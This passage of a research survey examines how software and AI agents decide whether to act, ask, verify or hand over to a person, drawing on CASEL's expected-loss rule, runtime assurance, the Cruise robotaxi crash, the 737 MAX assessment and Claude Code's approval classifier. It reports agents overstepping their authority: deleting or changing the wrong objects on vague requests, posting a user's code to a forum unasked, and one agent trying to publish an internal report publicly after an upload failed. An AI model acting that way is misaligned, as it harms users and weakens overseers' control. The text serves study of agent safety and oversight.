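If her answers are reliable and a wrong guess loses €200, asking is better than guessing whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 2.5%. In the third row, her answer is no more reliable than the agent's guess. If she names the evening ticket, the two tickets become equally likely, so the agent has no reason to switch and the €5 is wasted. Asking also doesn't help when the person shares the agent's false assumption. Crane, for instance, did not know how much authority his token carried.

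*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has positive information value only if the answer changes the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its later actions. An agent that is certain what its principal wants may therefore still need to ask before deleting something, because a "yes" gives it authorization it didn't have before.

### How agents select questions

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that lists the tool calls a request could mean and assigns each a probability. It scores a question by how much the answer should raise the probability of the most likely tool call, minus a penalty for asking about the same detail again. If a user says "call Alex from work" and only one of two Alexes has a work number, the question "Which Alex?" has no value. The agent scored 7–39% higher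 than strong alternatives on ambiguous requests and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. However, its formula ignores how much harm a wrong tool call would do, so calling the wrong number counts as much as buying the wrong shares.

Dong and colleagues include the stakes in their agent's decision to ask another question or stop. The agent asked questions to identify either one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. With the same cost per question in both tasks, it kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold had stopped. Across four kinds of task, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

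In the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent scored 5.01 when each question cost 0.05, against 3.65 for the best alternative. When each question cost 0.20, it scored −0.96, which was worse than the 0 scored by an agent that never asked. With accurate probabilities, asking questions that are worth more than they cost cannot lower the average score, so the model probably overestimated their value. Its probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, and the diseases carried higher stakes.

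Other methods, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), select the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, but the answer may not affect the result. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with their value-of-information method on ambiguous factual questions, where a simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With a small Llama model, the value-of-information method needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. A version that aimed to reduce uncertainty needed 6.9 for almost the same quality of answer (0.58 against 0.57).

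Under their method, an agent asks fewer questions when corrections are easy, because correcting a mistake can take the user less effort than answering a question first. This is sensible for a factual answer, but correcting an agent after it deletes a database does not restore the data. An agent that learns to rely on corrections in the first setting could be dangerous in the second unless it also accounts for the damage done before the correction.

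Letting a model think for longer did not help it ask better questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest it spent the extra effort composing an answer.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether an agent finds the few missing facts that change its decision. An operator holds these facts, and a program labels each with its regret, a measure of how much worse the decision is without it.

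The burden of a question is harder to measure than its benefit. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey in which an interruption's effect on people's work depended on its timing.

### Asking the user or checking the world

When an agent lacks information, the user is often the wrong person to ask. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,022 steps from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. It found 89.1% of the missing information in the system's records, rules or other facts about the world, and the other 10.9% with the user. An agent might ask a customer what she means by a "later" flight, but it should look up her ticket number itself.

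Their agent generates five interpretations of the request and estimates the probability of each possible next action under every interpretation. If different interpretations lead to different actions, it asks the user. If the next action is still unclear within each interpretation, it looks for evidence with tools that cannot change anything. It asks first because the facts it needs to look up may depend on the goal. (Like Lin and colleagues, they label uncertainty about the goal aleatoric, not epistemic.)

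A small Qwen model completed 28.2% of the tasks with this agent and 17.4% without it. The agent completed 25.2% when it could only ask and 22.9% when it could only verify. The agent by Suri and colleagues completed 21.1% in the same test. But the thresholds for asking and verifying depend only on uncertainty, so they are the same for a stock enquiry and a refund.

### CASEL's rule

CASEL, the simulated system by Zhang and colleagues whose error threshold appeared earlier, applies the expected-loss rule to every tool call. It estimates the probability p that the call is wrong and a consequence score c, which ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1. It then selects the available option with the lowest value of

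J = γ × p × c + 0.02 × k + 0.015 × q.

Here γ is the share of errors that remain after the check, k is the computing cost, and q is the cost of interrupting a person. The table applies this formula to three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The lowest available cost is in bold. (Zhang and colleagues list only three values of q for the four options, so the table assumes that verification has none. This does not affect the choices.)

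| Option | γ | k | q | Search, c = 0.05 | Reversible edit, c = 0.4 | Irreversible transfer, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | **0.010** | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| Verification | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| Sandbox | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.04 | unavailable | **0.045** | unavailable |
| Human approval | 0.04 | 2.2 | 0.65 | unavailable | unavailable | **0.061** |

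A sandbox is an isolated place to try an action before it takes effect. For the edit, p × c is 0.08, so the total for the sandbox is 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 1.6 + 0.015 × 0.04, or about 0.045. The agent therefore runs the search directly, tries the edit in a sandbox and sends the transfer to a person, although all three are equally likely to be wrong.

The choice for the transfer also depends on classifying it as irreversible. A sandbox would score 0.060, slightly better than approval, but CASEL does not allow sandboxes for irreversible actions. A wrong classification could therefore change the outcome, and at Railway the right classification for a deletion depended on the route the command took.

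### Results of the simulation

Zhang and colleagues simulated 6,000 runs of 20 actions and repeated this with 20 random seeds. Read-only actions made up 58% of the total, reversible changes 28% and irreversible changes 14%. A run counted as harmful if at least one failed action had a true consequence of 0.45 or more.

The main alternatives ranked actions by error probability, by consequence or by the product of the two, and applied the strongest available check to the highest-ranked actions. All methods except those in the first two rows of the table had the same computing budget. CASEL met this budget with cost weights about 0.58 times those in the worked example.

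| Method | Harmful runs | Average harm per run | Runs without any error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Verify every action (about twice the computing cost) | 15.47% | 0.180 | 58.8% | 0% |
| Rank by error probability | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Rank by their product | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
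| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 46.6% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget per run | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.8% | 4.3% |

CASEL halved the rate of harmful runs compared with ranking by error probability alone, but it had slightly fewer error-free runs because it spent less effort on errors that hardly mattered. The simple product of probability and consequence prevented harm at least as well as CASEL, but it sent 45% more actions to a person, about 2.5 per run against 1.7. CASEL's full formula therefore saves people's time but does not make the agent safer than the simple product does.

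Zhang and colleagues attribute most of CASEL's gain to matching the check to the action's reversibility, because the share of harmful runs rose to 15.53% without this matching. However, the version without it also lost the sandbox and human approval, the two strongest checks, and could use only verification. Verification left 15.47% of runs harmful even when it covered every action, so the result mainly reflects how weak that check is.

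In a further test with unclear requests, the user's intent was missing in 10% of actions, so a call could run correctly and still be wrong. Adding the option to ask the user a question cut harmful runs from 19.1% to 8.4%. Without that option, 18.5% of CASEL's runs were harmful with the same amount of computation, because verification and sandboxes cannot reveal what the user meant.

All these results assume that human approval leaves 4% of errors, a sandbox leaves 15%, and a question removes 95% of the errors caused by missing intent. Nobody measured these figures, and the one for approval is probably optimistic if people who see many requests stop reading them. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's rate of harmful runs rose to 21.0%, compared with 24.3% for ranking by error probability. CASEL still did better, but its advantage shrank from 7.7 percentage points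 to 3.3.

The comparison also favours methods that use consequence scores, because it counts only high-consequence failures as harmful. It is good evidence that an agent should consider consequences, provided someone can estimate them, but it does not show how much harm CASEL would prevent in a real company.

### Why the risk budget did worse

CASEL's optional budget is meant to limit the total risk of a run. It adds up p × c for every action that the agent executes directly. If the next action would push the total above 0.08, that action needs a check.

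The budget depends on what has already happened, but a check reduces only the risk of the next action. Suppose a run has used up its budget and the next action has an expected harm of 0.005. Verifying it prevents 0.58 × 0.005, or 0.0029, of expected harm. The same effort would prevent ten times as much if applied to an action with an expected harm of 0.05. In the simulation, the budget led to more checks on low-risk actions late in the run. With total computation held equal, this left less for riskier actions, and the share of actions sent to a person fell from 8.7% to 4.3%.

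The budget did not guarantee that harm would stay within its limit, either. The limit holds only if every estimate is at least as high as the true expected harm, but even calibrated estimates are often too low. In the simulation, 54% of the estimates for directly executed actions were too low. Harm from these actions exceeded the 0.08 budget by 2% on average, and a stricter budget of 0.04 by 10%. The budget also left out harm from errors that got past the checks, which made up about half of all the harm.

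### Small losses that add up

Even without a budget, the expected-loss rule accounts for small losses. Expected losses add up whether or not the errors are independent, so 1,000 actions with an expected loss of 0.005 each have a combined expected loss of 5, five times the highest score for a single action. If the losses are additive and no action affects the others, choosing the option with the lowest expected loss at each step also gives the lowest total.

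This stops being true when one action makes another more dangerous. Deleting one of ten backups is a nuisance, but deleting the last one may be a disaster. The consequence score then has to depend on what the agent has already done. A principal may also have a fixed limit on total losses, such as the amount that would bankrupt the company. In that case, the agent may do better to stop and report when it reaches the limit than to continue with extra checks on trivial steps.

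### Who sets the consequence scores

In CASEL, the operator gives each tool a fixed severity based on, for example, whether it can write data, how sensitive the data are and whether it transfers money. The system multiplies the severity by a factor for scope, such as the number of records or the amount of money, and caps the result at 1. An auditor can inspect the fixed list of severities, which is an advantage over scores the agent writes for itself.

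But the assessment of scope may depend on the mistaken assumption. At PocketOS, an agent that believed the volume was a staging copy would have assigned its deletion a low consequence score as well as a low probability of error. The score should therefore come from a source such as the cloud provider's inventory. Errors in the score can greatly increase harm. In the simulation, halving the consequence estimates raised CASEL's rate of harmful runs from 7.02% to 18.8%.

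The operator also decides whose losses count. The PocketOS deletion disrupted the rental firms and their customers as well as the company that ran the agent. A company that counts only its own losses, or gives great weight to its employees' time, will set a rule that lets the agent check too little.

The cap can hide this problem. With the weights in the worked example, verification is worthwhile only if p × c is above about 0.034. An irreversible action with the maximum score of 1 runs without any check if its estimated error probability is below 3.4%, and it goes to a person only if that probability is above 8.9%. Few companies would knowingly let an agent delete their main database with a 3% chance of being wrong. An operator can prevent this by lowering the cost weights or adding a tested risk threshold above which the agent can't act directly.

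### Losses without a limit

Removing the cap creates the opposite problem. If an outcome counts as infinitely bad, any action that could lead to it has an infinite expected loss, however small the probability. Checking does not help, because 4% of an infinite loss is still infinite. Almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, so an agent following the rule would never act. If doing nothing could also lead to an infinite loss, all the options tie and the rule gives no guidance.

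A very large finite loss has nearly the same effect. If a mistake could cost €1 billion and the task is worth €100, an agent that cannot check should act only if the probability of a mistake is below one in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

A practical compromise is to use finite losses for ordinary decisions and a separate rule for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe, such as requiring a person's approval whatever its estimated probability. Inaction still needs a realistic loss, because an infusion pump that stops or a backup that never runs can do serious harm.

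## Fallback actions and handing over to a person

A system that is no longer allowed to proceed needs a *fallback*, a simpler action or controller to switch to. This could be a braking manoeuvre, an undo command or a call to a person. The fallback has to work when something has already gone wrong, so engineers have to decide in advance what it is and when to use it.

### The Simplex architecture

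Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without endangering the equipment it controlled. It has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. It may be a neural network.
- The *safety controller* does little more than keep the system out of danger, and it is simple enough for engineers to verify.
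- The *decision module* checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the safety controller when necessary.

Engineers then have to verify only the safety controller and the decision module, because the system stays safe even if the advanced controller is faulty. The general name for this approach is *runtime assurance*. For example, if a drone has to stay inside a fenced area, a small program can pass on each movement command that would keep it inside and otherwise make it hover.

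The hard part is deciding when to switch. A vehicle moving at 4 m/s one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a collision. The decision module therefore has to act while recovery is still possible. Engineers first work out the *recoverable region*, R. It contains every state from which the safety controller, if it took over immediately, would keep the system safe from then on. At each check, the decision module does three things:

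1. It measures the current state, x.
2. It takes the proposed command, u, and calculates every state the system could reach before the next check, Δ seconds later, including the effects of disturbances such as wind.
3. It allows the command if all of these states are in R, and otherwise gives control to the safety controller.

In symbols, with ⊆ meaning "lies entirely within", the decision module allows u only if

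Reach(x, u, Δ) ⊆ R.

A system that starts in R therefore stays safe. If the module allows the command, the system will still be in R at the next check. If the module blocks the command, the safety controller takes over from a state in R, where that controller is known to work.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle is moving towards a wall at 4 m/s (the figures are invented). The safety controller brakes at 2 m/s², and the advanced controller could accelerate at up to 1 m/s² before the next check. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration.

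| Time between checks | Distance covered before the next check | Speed at the next check | Braking distance from that speed | Switch if the wall is closer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.41 m | 4.1 m/s | 4.20 m | 4.61 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.13 m | 4.5 m/s | 5.06 m | 7.19 m |

More frequent checks let the vehicle work closer to the wall, but the calculation assumes a dry floor. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, a vehicle that starts braking 4.61 m from the wall hits it at 2.6 m/s.

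The module also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. Engineers usually require a larger margin for this than for the first switch, because otherwise the two controllers could keep alternating.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter has a fallback of this kind, but it takes over from a pilot instead of an advanced controller. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. It takes control shortly before the aircraft would hit the ground.

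The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control and flies this recovery only when the predicted path is about to come within a set margin of the ground. Low altitude alone does not trigger it, because an aircraft in level flight just above a plain can still climb away.

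This late trigger limits needless activations. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at targets, and a system that often interrupted them would make the aircraft less useful and tempt them to switch it off. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, quotes a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early rescue in which the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second". Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override it.

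The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Both counts are undated, so the current total may be higher. In one case, described in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, a trainee lost consciousness and the system pulled the aircraft up. The US Navy will install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

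This is unusually direct evidence that a fallback works, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died. The counts do not show how often the system activated needlessly or failed to act. The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but this is a developer's estimate.

A simple fallback suits this task because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and climbing is nearly always safe. The recovery still depends on the assumptions that the map is correct, the aircraft's position estimate is accurate, and the aircraft can still climb.

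### The Cruise collision

A driverless car usually has no single manoeuvre that is as reliably safe as a climb is for an aircraft. Its standard fallback is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which often means pulling over and stopping. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite the name, this is only a stable stopped state and does not have to be the least risky option.

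On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

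Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent attributed the second movement to two wrong conclusions.

| What the software concluded | What was true | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The car had been in a side collision | It had run over a pedestrian | It chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
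| The car was not in an acceptable place to stop | It was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge | It began to move |

Either conclusion, if correct, would probably have kept the car where it was. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but never classified or tracked them.

A different check stopped the car by putting it into a degraded mode 5.8 seconds after the impact, because the trapped pedestrian was making one rear wheel turn differently from the others. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m. The check could limit the harm without identifying its cause because any unexplained difference between the wheels was enough to make the car stop.

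Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should have waited briefly for them, and that no car should move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. Stopping in a lane does cause problems, especially if it delays a fire engine, but a short wait after a collision adds little to them.

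Exponent and Koopman differ over the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman stresses Exponent's finding that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. They agree about the second movement. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without investigating.

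In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this incident.

Information was also lost after people became involved. One member of the remote team later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. But the team reported a minor collision. The first company-wide message that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

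### Stopping a software agent halfway

A software agent can usually stop at once, but stopping partway may leave the system it was changing in a worse state than before. Suppose an agent has to replace a password that ten services use to reach a database. If it cancels the old password before creating a new one, and a monitor stops it between those steps, all ten services lose access.

A safer order is to create the new password while the old one still works, update and test each service, and cancel the old password last. The agent can then stop after any step without causing an outage. This is the software counterpart of staying in the recoverable region, because the system can safely remain in or return from every intermediate state.

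Database *transactions* provide this protection automatically for some tasks. The database holds a group of changes as provisional, then either applies or discards them all. Staging does something similar for larger changes. The agent works on a copy, which replaces the live version only after testing or human review. For deletions, a delay like Railway's 48 hours gives anyone who still needs the data time to object.

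Undoing a change that has already taken effect is less reliable. Restoring yesterday's copy of a database also removes today's orders. A refund returns a mistaken payment but not the time lost, and an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. Ji and colleagues write that a single badly scoped command could drop a database, delete a release tag or lock an account, with "no clean undo".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fallback in a widely used coding agent. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks commands in place of a person. Edits to project files skip this check because people can review them through version control. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent is told to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user.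 If no user is present, it ends the process, which prevents further commands but does not undo earlier ones.

Letting the agent choose its own fallback also has risks. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, where anyone could have seen it. The classifier blocked this. If the agent had done nothing, the report would have stayed unshared.

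### The pilots in the 737 MAX safety assessment

Handing over to a person is also a fallback, but it works only if the person notices the problem, understands it and responds correctly in time. The longer the person needs, the earlier the system has to hand over. For an unexpected hazard at night, Exponent used a typical reaction time of two to three seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 17 to 25 m in that time, before it starts to brake.

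Boeing relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond when it assessed the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could counter this with switches on their control wheels, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

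The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made four assumptions that were consistent with official guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognize an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- This would not require exceptional skill or strength.
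- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorized.

Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are, so an optimistic assumption about the crew could also weaken the other protections.

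Boeing had tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but the engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would without simulating the false sensor reading. In flight, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator saw the trim wheel move, felt heavier controls and had an indication that the nose was dropping, while the accident crews had to interpret these signs together with the other alerts.

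The NTSB compared the accident flights with the previous flight of the Lion Air aircraft, which had the same fault and a different crew.

| Flight | Response to the nose-down movements |
|---|---|
| Previous Lion Air flight | After several movements, the captain switched off the electric trim, which drives the stabilizer. He switched it on again, saw the problem return, switched it off and continued with manual trim. |
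| Lion Air 610 | The crew countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | The crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft still tended to pitch down. Flight data suggest that the trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and another automatic movement followed. |

One crew recovered, so recovery was possible, but a safety assessment needs evidence that nearly every crew would recover. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB based these findings on preliminary accident reports, but the omission from the simulator tests does not depend on the details of the flights.

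The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and design aircraft so that a wrong response does less harm. It also called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the regulator and industry had found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular system design.

### Approval fatigue

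Permission prompts in software similarly assume that the user will recognize a dangerous command and reject it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts, so the prompts rarely stop a command. This figure does not show how many people read the prompts or how many of the approved commands were harmful. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so a 93% rate alone could suggest too much caution.

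To judge the reviewers, one needs to know how many dangerous commands they miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured this. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Anthropic also ran the classifier from auto mode on the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

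| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers' rejection rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

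This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose data is at risk. Anthropic designed auto mode and benefits if people trust it. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected.

The result matters for the CASEL simulation, which assumed that human approval leaves only 4% of errors uncaught. If it left 86%, the score for sending the irreversible transfer to a person would rise from 0.061 to 0.209. That is worse than executing the transfer without any check (0.180), and automatic verification (0.096) would become the best option. People probably examine an occasional bank transfer more carefully than the fiftieth command of an afternoon, so 86% is likely too pessimistic for that case. But an operator who relies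 on approvals should measure this rate instead of assuming it.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the protection. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Users approve 97% of prompts, by its latest figure, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. People may read plans more carefully than prompts, though they can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

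In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorize overwriting the project's history. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands.

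Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Because the testers' attention declined so quickly, this advice is most likely to work if requests for review are rare and look different from routine prompts.

### Displaying uncertainty to the reviewer

A confidence score next to each request could help a reviewer decide where to spend her limited time. The better the score separates right actions from wrong ones, the more it could help. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to check the 20 with the lowest confidence scores. The table assumes that she recognizes every wrong action she checks, and that the scores of right and wrong actions follow bell curves of equal width.

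| Ranking quality (AUROC) | Errors among the 20 checked actions |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 2 |
| 0.64 | 3 to 4 |
| 0.85 | 6 to 7 |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 10 |

Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs of at most 0.64 for coding agents that predicted their own success. A reviewer guided by these predictions would still miss more than half of the errors. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.85 for research agents, which would be much more useful, but the score was available only at the end of a run.

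The display can also do harm if it leads her to check less. Suppose she normally examines 20 random actions but now checks only those with a displayed risk above 50%. If the agent is overconfident and rates every action below that level, she checks nothing and misses all ten errors instead of eight. Better calibration would prevent this.

More information does not always help. The NTSB cites research in which competing alerts narrowed pilots' attention and delayed their responses or led them to set the wrong priorities. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the blocked airspeed probes. The NTSB therefore recommended displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

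An agent's explanation of its own action can also mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier became worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic now gives it only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Human reviewers may respond differently from a model.

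## How often language-model agents act beyond their authority

People who review an agent's commands miss many of the dangerous ones, so the risk depends heavily on how often agents propose them. Four benchmarks measure this on requests from users who intend no harm. UnderspecBench, built by Ji and colleagues, gives coding agents vaguely worded operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on clean-up, repair and deployment jobs. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, which covers ten areas of work and private life. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduces Blind-Act, the oldest of the four, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer.

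### Deciding what the user authorized

A request such as "tidy this folder" doesn't list the files an agent may delete. Researchers therefore have to define what the agent is allowed to do in each task before they can count violations.

| Benchmark | What counts as overreach | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| UnderspecBench | Changing anything but the intended object, or doing more than the task needs | A program compares the system before and after the run |
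| Overeager agents | Setting off one of several listed traps, such as deleting the only copy of a password file | Fixed rules search the logs and files |
| AuthorizationBench | Any action on a list drawn up for the task | A language model reads the run, with file checks as evidence |
| Blind-Act | Behaviour that matches a written description for the task | A language model reads the run |

In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts some of the user's code in a forum reply, from the user's account. The run counts as both a completed task and an overreach, because the user gave permission only to read the forum. Zhang and colleagues count such actions whether or not they do damage, but they count only the listed actions, so an agent that oversteps in some other way passes.

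People do not always agree on what counts as overreach. A human reviewer checked 100 AuthorizationBench runs and agreed with the grading model's verdict on overreach in 97. In one of the other three, an agent asked to send some performance dates to a booking agent also included the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The reviewer thought this went too far, but the grading model classified the additions as harmless context. UnderspecBench accepts only one safe action per task, and Ji and colleagues concede that it may sometimes penalize a defensible alternative.

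Fixed rules can also flag violations that didn't happen. In the overeager-agents benchmark, they flagged 25 of 50 sampled runs, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. The false alarms all came from one type of scenario, in which an empty folder could trigger a rule. That type accounted for 11 of the 62 violations recorded in one set of 500 Claude Code runs, so the benchmark's rates are probably somewhat too high.

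### Guessing at an unclear target

UnderspecBench words each of its 69 tasks in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wording varies in how clearly it states the intended action (four levels), how clearly it identifies the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). Descriptions of the target range from the name of one specific object to a phrase like "the old one", which fits several. The files, tools and correct action stay the same within each task, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

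Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in three agent programs. They switched off confirmation prompts, so nobody could stop a command. Every column in the table except the fifth gives shares of all runs.

| Program and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, among runs with an action | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
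| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but this range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. The choice of denominator also changes the ranking. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped most often overall because it nearly always acted, but when it acted, it was no more likely to overstep than the others. The share of all runs measures how often a request ends in a violation, while the share among runs with an action, which is close to selective risk, is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust an agent's unchecked actions.

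An unclear target did the most harm. When agents acted, safe success fell from 67.9% at the clearest level to 8.6% at the vaguest, and the share of runs that changed a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Agents were only a little less likely to act, doing so in 70.9% of runs at the clearest level and 59.5% at the vaguest, so in most cases they guessed. Unclear intent did less harm, with safe success falling from 50.9% to 29.4%, because an agent that knows the target can often work out what to do.

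Greater possible damage made almost no difference to how agents behaved. They acted in 65.5% of low-damage runs and 64.0% of high-damage runs, and safe success among them was 42.4% and 43.0%. An agent that followed the expected-loss rule would have checked or asked much more often in the high-damage runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something specific to ask about, while danger alone does not. However, the test conveyed the danger only through the wording of the request, and an agent might react more strongly to signs of a live system that it found for itself.

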